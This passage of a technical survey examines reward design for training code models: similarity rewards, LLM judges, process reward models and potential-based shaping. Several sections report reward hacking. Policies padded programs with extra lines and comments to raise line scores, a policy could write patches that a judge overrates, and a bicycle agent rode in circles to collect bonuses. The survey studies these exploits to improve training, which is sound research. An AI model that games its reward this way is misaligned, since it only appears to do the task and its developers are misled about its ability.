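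Another experiment in the same paper also points to the lack of signal. Ouyang and colleagues kept the test reward but revealed a random quarter of the reference solution's tokens during training, and none during evaluation. DiffuCoder then scored 68.1 on HumanEval, 60.9 on MBPP and 16.3 on LiveCodeBench, all higher than with the similarity reward. If a reference solution is available, using it to make the problem easier may therefore work better than rewarding similarity to it. However, revealing a random half of the tokens brought the HumanEval score back down to 54.5.

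The scoring rule also exaggerates some differences. Ouyang and colleagues count a problem as solved only if three sampled programs all pass. If a model solves a problem 90% of the time and its attempts are independent, it gets credit 73% of the time, and at 80% it gets credit 51% of the time. A reward can therefore raise the score substantially just by making a model more consistent. The comparison also omits the models' scores before reinforcement learning, so we can't tell how much of the HumanEval gap arose because rewarding similarity helped and how much because training on a nearly empty signal did harm.

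Ouyang and colleagues also divided the training problems into easy, medium and hard, based on how often a model had solved them. Among the single rewards, similarity gave the best HumanEval score after training on the easy problems, and static checking gave the best score after training on the hard ones. They conclude that similarity is most useful on easier problems. Similarity did rank higher against the other rewards on the easy problems, but its HumanEval score was lower after training on them (63.2) than after training on the hard ones (65.7).

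Adding similarity to a reward based on tests, format and syntax had mixed effects. It lowered DiffuCoder's scores from 53.0 to 49.6 on HumanEval, from 57.9 to 55.8 on MBPP and from 10.7 to 8.4 on LiveCodeBench. It raised Dream-Coder's scores from 67.1 to 70.9 on HumanEval and from 61.0 to 62.5 on MBPP, and left its LiveCodeBench score at 9.3. In the runs that included similarity, most of the growth in total reward came from the components that were easy to satisfy, while the test component remained low.

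### Patches for real repositories

The practical case for rewarding similarity is stronger when tests are hard to run. To test a patch for a real project, someone must first build a working environment with the right dependencies. In *SWE-RL*, Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025) avoided this by using the public record of past changes on GitHub. They collected about 11 million pull requests, which are proposed code changes that developers discuss and merge, and selected bug fixes linked to a description of the bug. The model gets the description and the full contents of the relevant files, and must write the fix.

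A response in the wrong format gets −1. Otherwise, the reward is the textual similarity between the model's patch and the one the developers merged, on a scale from 0 to 1. The comparison comes from Python's standard library. It finds the longest stretch that the two texts share, repeats the search on either side of it, and computes

similarity = 2 × matching characters / total characters in both texts

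Suppose the developers' fix contains the line `for i in range(n + 1):`. If the model writes `n - 1`, the loop stops too early, but 21 of 22 characters match and the similarity is 0.95. If it writes `1 + n`, the line is correct, but the similarity is only 0.91.

Wei and colleagues trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a general model with 70 billion parameters, for 1,600 steps with 16 responses per problem. The trained model solved 41.0% of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues that checks patches by running tests. At the time, this was the best published result for a model with fewer than 100 billion parameters.

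That figure depends on tests as well as on the training reward. For each issue, the model wrote 500 patches and 30 tests intended to reproduce the bug. The system then ran the tests and submitted the highest-ranked patch. With 20 patches per issue, it solved 33.6% of issues.

In a simpler comparison, each model gets the right files and a single attempt. The original Llama solved 5.4% of the issues and the trained model 34.8%. But only 12.2% of the original model's answers were in the correct format, compared with 95.6% after training. Among correctly formatted answers, the original model solved about 44% and the trained model about 36%. Much of the apparent sixfold gain therefore came from learning to write edits in the correct format. These figures don't show that the original model's repairs were better, since it may have got the format right mainly on easier issues.

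A fairer baseline is a version that Wei and colleagues fine-tuned on worked examples made from the same pull requests, along with other coding and general data. It produced the correct format 96.2% of the time and solved 29.6% of the issues. The model trained on similarity solved 26 more of the 500 issues, a gain of 5.2 points. Its score on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests, also rose from 76.2% to 79.9%, while the fine-tuned model's fell to 73.2%. Here, rewarding textual similarity produced more code that passed tests the model had never seen, including on a different kind of task.

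Wei and colleagues also tried a reward of 1 for a patch identical to the developers' and 0 for any other correctly formatted patch. The format improved about as much as before, but the repairs improved less. The average reward was still around zero at the end of training, because real patches vary too much for exact matches to be common. Partial credit for similarity let the model learn from groups of attempts that contained no exact match. However, the experiment compared only these two measures of similarity, and no run used test results as the reward. Wei and colleagues note that their similarity reward may discourage patches that fix the bug in another way.

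### Comparing text or meaning

Because correct patches can look different, a reward could compare what patches do instead of how they are written. A December 2025 project tried this for repository repairs with a 14-billion-parameter model. A separate 72-billion-parameter model was asked whether each generated patch was equivalent in meaning to the developers' patch, and the reward was the probability it assigned to "yes".

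They compared it with textual similarity computed in the manner of Wei and colleagues. Each reward also had a version in which any score below 0.5 became 0. The table gives the share of SWE-bench Verified issues solved, averaged over four runs, when the model received either the right files or the four files that a search ranked highest:

| Training reward | Right files given | Files from search |
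|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 41.7% | 38.8% |
| Text | 42.6% | 41.2% |
| Text, with scores below 0.5 set to 0 | 42.8% | 41.6% |
| Meaning | 43.0% | 42.3% |
| Meaning, with scores below 0.5 set to 0 | 42.9% | 42.1% |

Every reward improved the starting model, and comparing meaning worked slightly better than comparing text. The developers concluded that text scores below 0.5 are unreliable, since removing them helped. This makes sense because two patches that fix a bug in different places may share only a few lines with the reference, so whether they score 0.2 or 0.3 depends mostly on incidental wording. GRPO can turn these small differences into large advantages. Removing low meaning scores did not raise the average, so they still seem to carry some information.

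The differences are very small, though. Setting low text scores to 0 gained 0.2 points with the right files and 0.4 with the search results, or one and two issues out of 500. The share of issues solved in at least one of four attempts rose somewhat more, from 57.0% to 58.0% with the right files and from 54.0% to 55.2% with the search results.

Scores also varied when the same developers kept the meaning reward and changed only the maximum length of the training prompts, from 16,000 to 40,000 tokens in four steps. Scores ranged from 42.8% to 44.1% with the right files and from 41.5% to 42.7% with the search results. These ranges are wider than the gaps between the text and meaning rewards. With the search results, every reward improved on the starting model by at least 2.4 points, and that gain is better supported than any ranking of the rewards.

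The full training used the version that compares meaning, without the cutoff. This stage raised the 14-billion-parameter model from 39.6% to 43.1%. When a model judges whole patches, however, a policy can learn to write patches that the judge overrates.

### Agreement among the model's own programs

All of these rewards need a reference solution. Yang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Code LLMs*, replaced it with the structure that appears most often among the model's own programs. They wanted to make models less sensitive to badly worded requests, which they simulated by adding typos, swapping in synonyms or rephrasing the whole text. They trained on the benchmark's own requests, altered in these ways, without tests or solutions.

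The model first tries to clean up the request and writes 64 programs for the cleaned version. The system parses each program into an AST and replaces the names of variables, functions and arguments with standard placeholders. It then clusters programs with identical trees and picks one from the largest cluster as the target. Next, the model writes 32 programs for the original, badly worded request, and GRPO rewards those that resemble the target. The similarity score compares the programs' text rather than their trees. Half of the score is based on the number of character edits needed to turn one program into the other, and half on the share of distinct tokens they have in common.

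Similarity makes up half of the full reward, while producing a code block and avoiding repetition make up a quarter each. A 1.3-billion-parameter model's HumanEval score rose from 53.0% to 55.5% on requests with typos, from 54.3% to 59.1% on requests with synonyms swapped in, and from 56.1% to 62.2% on rephrased requests. Averaged over these three kinds of alteration and three benchmarks, this model gained 4.0 points and a 32-billion-parameter model gained 3.0.

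Yang and colleagues then ran the benchmark's tests on the targets and on 32 sampled programs per problem, to see whether the targets, chosen by agreement, were correct. With rephrased requests, the target passed on 62.8% of problems, compared with 55.8% for a randomly chosen program. With synonyms, the figures were 56.7% and 44.2%. The correlation between a program's reward and whether it passed was 0.37 to 0.41, higher than CodeBLEU's on MBPP-Eval, but the targets were often wrong.

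Rewarding agreement can also reinforce a mistake. Suppose five of eight programs for the list task are correct, but two use a loop, two use `max` and one sorts the list. The other three all use a loop with the comparison reversed. The broken loop is then the largest cluster, so training pushes the policy towards it. Yang and colleagues list both causes among their method's limitations: models can share a bug, and correct programs with different structures end up in different clusters. A program that matches the target perfectly may therefore be wrong, unlike one that perfectly matches a reference solution.

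In the ablation, training on similarity alone did not improve the model on requests with typos, even though similarity correlated with correctness at 0.38 for them. The model scored 50.6%, compared with 53.0% before training. Training on the format and repetition rewards without similarity left the score at 53.0%, and using all three rewards raised it to 55.5%. These scores span only about eight HumanEval problems, so the exact order of the variants is uncertain. On rephrased requests, similarity alone raised the score from 56.1% to 59.1%.

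### When similarity helps and when it misleads

Rewarding similarity is most likely to help a weak model that often fails for simple reasons. PPOCoder's small models often wrote code that did not compile, and Llama rarely produced a correctly formatted edit. Making the output more like any working program fixes such problems. Ordinary fine-tuning or a simple format check may fix them too, as the results for SWE-RL and DiffuCoder suggest, so a fair test of similarity rewards should include one of these as a baseline.

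Easy tasks with one natural solution also suit similarity rewards. If nearly every correct program has the same structure, differences from the reference are more likely to be errors, so similarity can rank programs for the same problem reasonably well. Similarity is less reliable on easy tasks with several natural solutions, such as the list task.

The case for rewarding similarity is strongest when running tests is impractical, because the only alternative to this weak signal is no signal. The developers who compared text with meaning chose their rewards on this basis. For contest problems, where tests were available, they rewarded only programs that passed every test. They rewarded similarity for repository patches because running each patch in its own environment would have limited how many tasks they could train on.

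Similarity is a misleading reward when a model already writes plausible code and its remaining errors are as small as the reversed comparison in the list task. More of a model's failures are likely to be of this kind as it improves, so a similarity reward that helped early in training may later favour the wrong programs.

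## Building a learned reward for each line or step

Reversing a comparison in a program hardly changes its similarity reward. A process reward model (PRM) can lower its score at the faulty line, but it needs training data that show where programs go wrong. Unit tests only run on complete programs, so developers need a way to turn results for whole programs into labels for individual lines or steps.

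### CodeRL's critic

*CodeRL* (Le, Wang and colleagues, 2022) used a second model, called the critic, to build such a reward. The critic takes a problem and a complete program and predicts which of four results the tests will give: a compile error, a crash, a failed test or a full pass. It computes a list of numbers for each token, merges these lists into one and converts that list into four probabilities, one for each result.

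To score single tokens, Le and colleagues skip the merging and convert each token's list separately. Each token then gets a weight, which is the probability the critic assigns at that token to the result the tests really gave:

strength of update = (reward − reward of the comparison program) × critic's probability of the actual result

The comparison program is the one the policy writes when it always picks the most probable token. Suppose it passes and earns a reward of +1, while a sampled program fails a test and earns −0.3. The difference, −1.3, is multiplied at each token by the probability the critic assigns to "failed test". If that probability is 0.9 at one token and 0.3 at another, the updates have strengths of −1.17 and −0.39, so training discourages the first token three times as strongly as the second.

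The critic's weights are always positive, so they scale how much each token counts but cannot turn a penalty into a reward. Whether training encourages or discourages a program depends on the tests. However, the critic was trained on labels for whole programs, which don't show where an error is, so a high weight on a token is weak evidence that the token caused the failure.

Le and colleagues decided against comparing partial programs with the reference solution, because of the poor correlation between similarity and correctness.

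### Finding the first bad line

To label a line, Dai and colleagues keep the program up to and including that line (the prefix) and have the policy write the rest up to 20 times. The prefix gets the label +1 if any of the completed programs passes all the tests, and −1 if none does.

Sampling and testing completions after every line would take a lot of compute, so the method uses a binary search, which halves the range of possible positions with each check. In an example with a five-line response, the search starts in the middle and keeps lines 1 to 3. At least one completion passes, so these lines get +1 and the first bad line must be line 4 or 5. The search then keeps lines 1 to 4. All 20 completions fail, so line 4 is the first bad line, and lines 4 and 5 get −1.

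This took two checks and at most 40 completions, compared with 100 for checking all five lines. The search saves more completions on longer responses. Responses in their data average about 16 lines, which takes at most five checks, or 100 completions instead of 320.

A wrong line can be labelled +1, because the label means only that this policy can still finish the program so that it passes the tests. In the earlier task of returning the largest item of a list, suppose a program starts with `best = 0` instead of `best = items[0]`. The usual loop would then return 0 for a list of negative numbers. But if one of the 20 completions ignores `best` and returns `max(items)`, the faulty line gets +1.

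A perfect programmer could turn almost any prefix into a correct program, for example by overwriting the bad values or redefining the function further down. The labels are informative only because the policy usually continues the way its code began. Because the labels depend on the policy, a correct line can also get −1 if it begins an approach that the policy rarely completes.

Dai and colleagues show what looks like such a case. In a program that should find the shortest safe password, the search accepts a helper function and then rejects the line `def generate_strong_password():`, though a function header without arguments is hardly a mistake. The trained PRM scores the header at +0.87 and the next line, `password = "a"`, at +0.93, and its scores turn negative only at the logic that follows. The PRM's prediction seems more sensible than the label, probably because the PRM had learned from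 many other programs in which such headers were harmless.

### Training on the line scores

The PRM has to work on programs from different stages of training, so Dai and colleagues collected responses from four checkpoints of an earlier run that used only test results. For Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, the checkpoints were steps 50, 100, 150 and 200 of about 300. They sampled five responses per problem at each checkpoint. The training set had about 30,000 coding problems.

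The PRM starts as a copy of the PPO critic from that earlier run. It then learns to predict the labels with a squared-error loss, which worked better than cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. With squared error, the best prediction is the average label, which is 0.4 if 70% of similar prefixes are labeled +1 and 30% are labeled −1.

During reinforcement learning, the policy gets a small reward at the end of each line in addition to the usual 1 or 0 from the tests. The line rewards have a weight of 0.25 if the program fails and 0.025 if it passes, because Dai and colleagues wanted them to guide the policy when it had no solution and influence it as little as possible once it had one.

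In the final version of the reward, a program's line scores average between −1 and +1. Before the KL penalty, a failing program can therefore receive at most 0.25, and a passing one receives at least 0.975. A failing program can't score higher than a passing one, as it could with PPOCoder's similarity scores. When every attempt fails, though, the policy learns only from the line scores, because they are the only part of the reward that differs between programs.

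Finding the ends of lines took some work because Qwen's tokenizer often merges a line break with the characters before it, such as a closing bracket and a colon. Dai and colleagues picked the 50 most frequent tokens that contain a line break and gave line rewards only at those tokens.

### What the line scores added

Dai and colleagues also used the PRM to initialize PPO's critic. This leaves the reward unchanged and only gives the critic a better first estimate of how well a partial program will turn out. The policy therefore doesn't benefit directly from writing code that the PRM overrates. GRPO can't use this method because it has no critic.

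They tested both uses on Qwen2.5-7B and on Doubao-Lite, an in-house ByteDance model of similar size. The table gives pass@1 in percent:

| Model | Use of the PRM | HumanEval | MBPP | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None (tests only) | 73.8 | 62.4 | 27.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Critic's starting point | 75.4 | 63.1 | 29.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Line rewards | 76.0 | 63.4 | 28.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Both | 74.3 | 65.4 | 30.1 |
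| Doubao-Lite | None (tests only) | 65.1 | 61.9 | 28.2 |
| Doubao-Lite | Critic's starting point | 69.8 | 63.3 | 28.2 |
| Doubao-Lite | Line rewards | 70.0 | 62.1 | 28.9 |
| Doubao-Lite | Both | 70.9 | 63.8 | 29.8 |

Changing the reward and giving the critic a better starting point together raised LiveCodeBench scores by 2.6 points for Qwen and 1.6 for Doubao-Lite, or about 16 and 10 of the 612 tasks. The better starting point alone raised Qwen's score by 2.1 points, most of its total gain. It did not improve Doubao-Lite's LiveCodeBench score, but it raised that model's HumanEval score by 4.7 points.

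The LiveCodeBench results don't support the main argument for step rewards, which is that they help on hard problems where every attempt fails. With both uses, Qwen went from 1.4% to 1.7% on the hard tasks and Doubao-Lite from 1.7% to 1.6%. Qwen gained most on easy tasks (60.9% to 66.3%) and Doubao-Lite on medium ones (7.2% to 12.0%). Perhaps the policies were too weak for the hard tasks. If a policy can't correctly finish a program from any prefix, every line gets −1 and the labels add no information beyond the failed test.

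Response length had a clearer effect. Training with the PRM improved results for responses of more than 100 tokens but had a neutral or slightly negative effect on shorter ones. Dai and colleagues suggest that for short programs, on problems the policy has already explored well, the PRM acts much like a biased prediction of the final result.

The choice of training data decided whether the PRM helped at all. Dai and colleagues compared four selections for Doubao-Lite:

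| Responses used to train the PRM | Number | Lines labelled −1 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 838,000 | 44% | 26.9 |
| All except those for problems with no usable prefix in any response | 630,000 | 24% | 27.8 |
| Only those for problems with mixed results | 485,000 | 28% | 26.9 |
| Only failing responses with a usable prefix | 352,000 | 13% | 29.8 |

The model trained without any PRM scored 28.2, so three of the four selections lowered its score and only the last raised it. Each response in that last selection begins well and then goes wrong, so the PRM has to learn what changed. If every response to a problem passes, or every one fails from the first line, the PRM can predict the labels by recognizing the problem, without learning about the code. Within the best selection, LiveCodeBench scores rose as Dai and colleagues collected more responses per problem.

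### Extra lines and extra comments

The line scores didn't work at first because the policy learned two ways to raise them without writing better code. One was to write more lines, since a program's line scores were added together. Before weighting, a program with 10 lines scored at 0.8 each earned 8 points, while one with 40 such lines earned 32. Dai and colleagues fixed this by dividing each score by the number of lines in the response, so that both programs earn 0.8.

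The policy could still raise its average score by adding comments. A comment doesn't affect what the program does, so after a good prefix it would also get a good label, and comments are easier to write than correct code. Suppose a program has three lines scored at +0.9 and then two at −0.7, for an average of 0.26. Inserting five comments after the third line, each scored at +0.9, raises the average to 0.58.

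To remove this incentive, Dai and colleagues gave comments the label 0 when they trained the PRM. The same five comments would then lower the average to 0.13. But if a program's total is negative, comments scored at 0 would raise its average. If one line scores +0.9 and four score −0.7, the average is −0.38, and five comments would halve the penalty to −0.19. The change also doesn't cover needless code, so five superfluous assignments early in the program, each scored at +0.9, would raise the average as the comments originally did.

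With a weight of 0.25, these remaining incentives are small compared with the reward for passing the tests. They matter most on problems where every attempt fails, because the line scores then determine which programs training favours.

### Labels from edited solutions

Sampling up to 100 completions for each program takes a lot of compute, and the labels depend on what the policy is able to finish. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Process-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, avoid both problems by starting with a reference solution. In their method, PRLCoder, a larger model either mutates one line or block to change what it does, or refactors it to do the same thing in another way. The rest of the solution stays the same, and the tests then run on the whole program. If it passes, the edited part is labeled "chosen"; otherwise, it is labeled "rejected". The reward model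 receives the code only up to the edit.

In the list task, changing `x > best` to `x < best` would make the tests fail, so the changed line is labeled "rejected". Changing `best = items[0]` to `best = items[-1]` would be harmless, so that line is labeled "chosen". The faulty `best = 0`, which might get +1 from Dai and colleagues' method, would be labeled "rejected" if one test contains only negative numbers, because the original loop would still follow it.

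These labels show only whether a line works with the remaining lines of one particular solution. If the larger model renamed the variable `best` and wrote `top = items[0]`, the program would crash because the lines below still use `best`, and a line that is fine in itself would be labeled "rejected". The examples are also edited reference solutions rather than the policy's own attempts, although Ye and colleagues found that the kinds of errors overlapped considerably.

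They trained a 6.7-billion-parameter model on APPS+ and tried two ways of using the labels. One was PPO with a PRM. Unlike Dai and colleagues, they did not add test results to this reward, so the tests influenced the policy only through the labels. The other was direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the chosen code more likely than the rejected code without training a reward model. The table compares pass@1 with PPOCoder and StepCoder, which learn from results for whole programs:

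| Method | Competition problems | All problems |
|---|---|---|
| Model before this training | 4.0% | 29.1% |
| PPOCoder | 6.4% | 32.1% |
| StepCoder | 8.6% | 36.1% |
| PRLCoder, PPO with a PRM, labels for lines | 8.0% | 35.2% |
| PRLCoder, DPO, labels for lines | 8.4% | 36.7% |
| PRLCoder, DPO, labels for blocks | 11.8% | 38.8% |

Ye and colleagues report that DPO with labels for blocks of code gained 2.7 points over the best method that learns from whole-program results. Their version with a learned step reward, or process reward model (PRM), beat PPOCoder but finished 0.9 points behind StepCoder, which needs no PRM. So the experiment supports labeling parts of programs more than using a PRM as a reward.

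The reward model had an accuracy of about 75%, which Ye and colleagues give as a possible reason for the weaker PPO result. They also found that unimportant lines interfered with the reward model's training and that it did poorly on lines late in long programs. They prompted the policy not to add comments so that these wouldn't interfere with the step rewards.

The PRM version did somewhat better on other benchmarks. It solved 22.6% of LiveCodeBench problems, compared with 20.3% before training and 21.4% for RLTF, a method that uses the location of error messages. DPO did better than both methods, solving 24.2%.

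### Sharing out a fixed reward

The exploits with extra lines and comments worked because the line scores changed a program's total reward. *BOOSTAPR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, May 2026), a method for program repair, keeps the total fixed and uses line scores only to divide it. It trains one model to score a whole patch and another to score each run of consecutive added or deleted lines. The second model's scores become shares that add up to 1, and each run receives its share of the patch's score.

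Suppose a patch scores 0.8 and contains three edits with line scores of 1, 0.5 and 0. BoostAPR's formula turns these into shares of about 67%, 24% and 9%, so the edits receive 0.53, 0.20 and 0.07. If the policy adds a pointless fourth edit, the line scores can't raise the total above 0.8. The policy could still exploit the whole-patch score, because that is also a prediction. BoostAPR used test results to train both reward models, but not to reward the policy during PPO.

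The labels for the line model come from test results and error messages. If a patch passes the tests, all its edits count as good. If it fails, the system marks down the edits that appear in the stack trace, the list of function calls that led to the error. This method labelled 62% of the 9,248 failing examples. For another 27%, the trace showed only which functions were involved. The remaining 11% came from patches that could not be applied, and all their edits got the same label. People who checked the labels agreed with 82% of those from direct traces, but only 64% of those from the rougher rules used for the other failing examples.

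Li, Wang and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on Python repositories. On SWE-bench Verified, PPO with only the whole-patch score solved 38.3% of issues, and adding the line shares raised this to 40.7%, or 12 more issues out of 500. Scores varied by 0.3 to 0.5 points over three training runs per version, so the gain is unlikely to be chance. The gain was larger on Defects4J, a set of 835 bugs in Java, which the training data did not include. The rate rose from 19.2% to 24.8%. With GRPO instead of PPO, the line shares added 2.3 points on SWE-bench Verified and 3.7 on Defects4J.

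Better labels seem to have mattered here too. The line shares added 3.6 points where the training data contained similar cases with direct traces, and 1.1 where only the rougher rules applied. The unit of credit mattered less than one might expect. Spreading the reward evenly over all tokens gave 37.6% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 39.1% when it was divided among larger blocks of changes and 40.3% when it was divided among single statements.

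### Step rewards for agents and test writers

Several 2026 projects apply step rewards to longer tasks, where a step is a tool call or a stage of reasoning instead of a line. *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair* (2026) has one of the cleaner comparisons. It continued two runs from the same checkpoint with the same overall reward, but in one, a score for each step also determined how much that step counted in the update. With step scores, the share of repairs that compiled and were correct rose from 48.0% to 53.0%, and the repairs took fewer steps.

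*Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (Gan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write tests that expose a bug in a given program. The model analyses the bug, designs an input and predicts the correct output, and a process reward model (PRM) scores each of these steps. The step scores count only if the finished test works, because the PRM may be unreliable on unfamiliar attempts. The 7-billion-parameter model wrote a working test for 28.8% of tasks on one benchmark, against 25.9% for an earlier method that rewards only the outcome. The new method also learns from tests that trigger the bug but predict the wrong output, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the step scores.

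A model called a "process reward model" may score whole attempts rather than individual steps during training. *SWE-TRACE* (Han, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses the name for a model that judges an agent's whole attempt against criteria such as editing the right files and not repeating useless checks. The policy gets one score per attempt, so the reward does not help assign credit to individual steps.

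Other researchers measure a step's value directly instead of predicting it. A software environment can be copied at any point, so *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) runs an alternative branch from a copy and uses the difference in outcome as the step's advantage. This avoids a PRM's prediction errors but requires extra runs throughout training.

Such runs can use more compute than their benefit justifies. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a reward that scores each step by sampling continuations from it. These continuations made up 91% of all generated tokens. The step reward was ahead of ordinary GRPO after the same number of training updates, but it ended 14.3 percentage points behind with the same number of generated tokens and 7.8 points behind with the same training time.

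A trained PRM moves this computation to the start and can then score each program with little compute. The initial computation is still large. For Qwen, Dai and colleagues kept 165,000 responses with a usable prefix. Nearly all of these must have needed at least one check in which all 20 completions failed, which comes to roughly 3 million completions. The reinforcement learning run itself needed about 1.2 million responses (300 steps of 4,096). Dai and colleagues compared their methods after similar amounts of reinforcement learning, so their results don't show whether the compute used to build the PRM would have achieved more in ordinary training.

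### Where the labels go wrong

Too few completions can make a good prefix look bad. If the policy finishes a prefix correctly 5% of the time, there is a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) that all 20 completions fail. At a 1% success rate, the chance is 82%. These errors are most common on hard problems, where even a correct first line can get −1. That may be why Dai and colleagues got better results after removing problems where no response had a usable prefix.

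Binary search can spread such an error over many lines. If a check after line 8 of a 16-line program wrongly fails, lines 8 to 16 all get −1, and the search continues only among the first seven lines, so it never checks a longer prefix. A wrong failure is especially likely if the decisive idea comes in line 9, because the policy may rarely find that idea by itself but easily finish the program once given that line.

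Step labels are still noisy when they depend on the number of successes rather than on finding a single one. Gan and colleagues sample eight completions after each step and call a step good if the success rate is at least 90% of what it was before the step. Even a drop from eight successes to seven fails this condition. If the true success rate is 50% both before and after a step, the step will be labeled bad by chance 40% of the time. Gan and colleagues therefore have another language model judge each step, and keep an attempt only if the two sets of labels agree on every step.

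*FunPRM* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) treats each function as a step. It corrects noisy labels so that a process reward model (PRM) trained on them better predicts the test results of finished programs. It uses the PRM only to pick the best of several finished programs, not to train the policy. The correction raised the share of solved problems from 80.2% to 80.9%, which is one more problem out of 131.

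Weak tests cause the opposite error, where wrong code gets a positive label. Ye and colleagues noticed this in an early version of PRLCoder that used MBPP, where each problem has only three tests. Some mutated lines were wrong but still passed, so they had a language model write more tests. The problem is worse when a prefix needs only one passing completion among many to get +1. Suppose that no completion can make a prefix correct, but each has a 2% chance of passing the tests anyway. With 20 completions, the prefix gets +1 about 33% of the time. Sampling more completions lowers the chance that a good prefix gets −1, but with weak tests it also raises the chance that a bad one gets +1.

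Even with perfect tests and unlimited completions, a faulty line can get a good label because a later line makes up for it. For example, a completion can ignore `best = 0` and return `max(items)`. Training may then make the faulty line more common. Lines after an error are also hard to label. If line 4 is wrong, Dai and colleagues also give line 5 the label −1, even if a correct program would contain the same line. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), which deals with reasoning in general, defines labels by the position of the first wrong step, because it may be unclear what "correct" means for later steps.

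Labels can also become outdated as the policy improves. Suppose an early checkpoint successfully completes a certain prefix 2% of the time and a later one 20% of the time. The chance that 20 completions all fail drops from 67% to 1%, so a prefix that probably got −1 would now almost certainly get +1. A PRM trained on the old labels would still discourage it. Gan and colleagues' setup has a related mismatch from the start, because a 32-billion-parameter model writes the completions while the models they train have 3 and 7 billion parameters. A step can get a good label because the larger model can successfully continue from it, even if the model being trained cannot.

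The policy's code also changes during training. Dai and colleagues collected the PRM's training data from four checkpoints of a run without a PRM. A policy rewarded for high line scores may start to write programs unlike any in that data. The PRM may score these programs wrongly, because it was not trained on their outcomes.

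## When an added reward changes which program scores best

Even if every line score were accurate, adding the scores to the test result could change which program gets the highest total reward. Reinforcement learning researchers encountered this problem long before they trained code models. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides, cites a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles around the starting point.

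In Klassen's simplified version, an agent loses 1 point for every move and earns 100 for reaching the goal. Adding a 3-point bonus for moving forward makes each forward move worth +2, while a move back still loses 1. Going forward and back earns a net 1 point each time, so an agent that keeps doing this eventually collects more than the 100 points for reaching the goal.

### Bonuses that cancel out

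Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, solved this by giving each state a number, called its potential, and paying only for changes in it:

bonus = γ · Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Φ is the potential and γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In the bicycle example, suppose γ is 1 and each move forward raises the potential by 3. A move back then subtracts 3 extra points, so going forward and back loses 2 points in total, as it did without the bonus.

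For a code model, the state is the problem plus the code written so far, and a move is the next token or line. Klassen suggests using an approximation of the state's value as the potential. That value is the expected remaining reward under the best policy. A PRM's score is a natural candidate because it already estimates how promising the code so far is.

With γ = 1, the bonuses for a program of T lines add up to

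(Φ₁ − Φ₀) + (Φ₂ − Φ₁) + … + (Φ_T − Φ_T₋₁) = Φ_T − Φ₀

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so it cancels. With discounting, the sum is γᵀΦ_T − Φ₀. The starting potential Φ₀ depends only on the problem, so it is the same for every program. If the final potential Φ_T is zero, the bonuses change every program's total by the same amount, which leaves unchanged both the tests' ranking of programs and the ranking of policies by average reward.

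Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the task, any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy score best.

### Why the potential must end at zero

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example in which a leftover potential changes which outcome scores best. An agent can finish in a state with a reward of 100 or in one with no reward. If their potentials are 10 and 1,000 respectively, and the agent starts from a potential of 0, the undiscounted totals are 110 and 1,000, so the agent scores higher by finishing in the state with no reward.

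Grześ had earlier proposed leaving out the last bonus, but this doesn't solve the problem, because the same imbalance can exist one step before the end. The potential itself has to be zero wherever an attempt stops, including at a time limit, so for a code model it also has to be zero when a program is cut off at the maximum length.

A similarity bonus at the end of a program, such as the one in PPOCoder, is a leftover of this kind. It is equivalent to a potential that stays at zero until the last token, when it jumps to the similarity score. The bonuses add up to that score, which differs between programs, so a broken copy of the reference loop could outscore a correct one-line solution in the list task. To restore the guarantee, developers would have to reward gains in similarity line by line and subtract the total at the end.

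*Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) describes a method that divides an attempt into segments and rewards each segment's gain in similarity to a reference attempt. If the attempt fails, the method deliberately lets the policy keep these rewards as partial credit. This provides a signal when every attempt fails, but the theorem no longer applies.

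### What the guarantee costs

The cancellation also removes most of the help that developers want from an added reward. When GRPO gives one reward to a whole program, potential-based shaping changes every reward in the group by −Φ₀, and subtracting the group's mean removes it. If all eight programs fail, all eight advantages are still zero, even if the PRM scored their lines differently.

Shaping can therefore help only methods that assign credit within a program. The table shows an invented program of four lines that fails its tests, with γ = 1:

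| Line | Potential before | Potential after | Bonus | This bonus plus all later ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | +0.3 | −0.2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | +0.1 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.6 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0 (end) | −0.1 | −0.1 |

A method that judges each line by its own bonus would encourage the first two lines and discourage line 3, where the program went wrong. A method that counts all later rewards would use the last column. Each number there is the negative of the potential before the line, so it doesn't depend on what the policy wrote in that line. Averaged over many samples, these numbers favour no line over any other. They can make the updates less noisy, but the average direction of the updates still depends only on the test results. PPO can fall anywhere between these two extremes, depending on its settings.

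Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner that receives these bonuses makes the same updates as one that gets no bonuses but starts with its value estimates set according to the potential. Dai and colleagues' use of a PRM to initialize PPO's critic is therefore closer to potential-based shaping than their use of it to reward individual lines. This is only an analogy, and *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against assuming the equivalence for nonlinear models such as neural networks.

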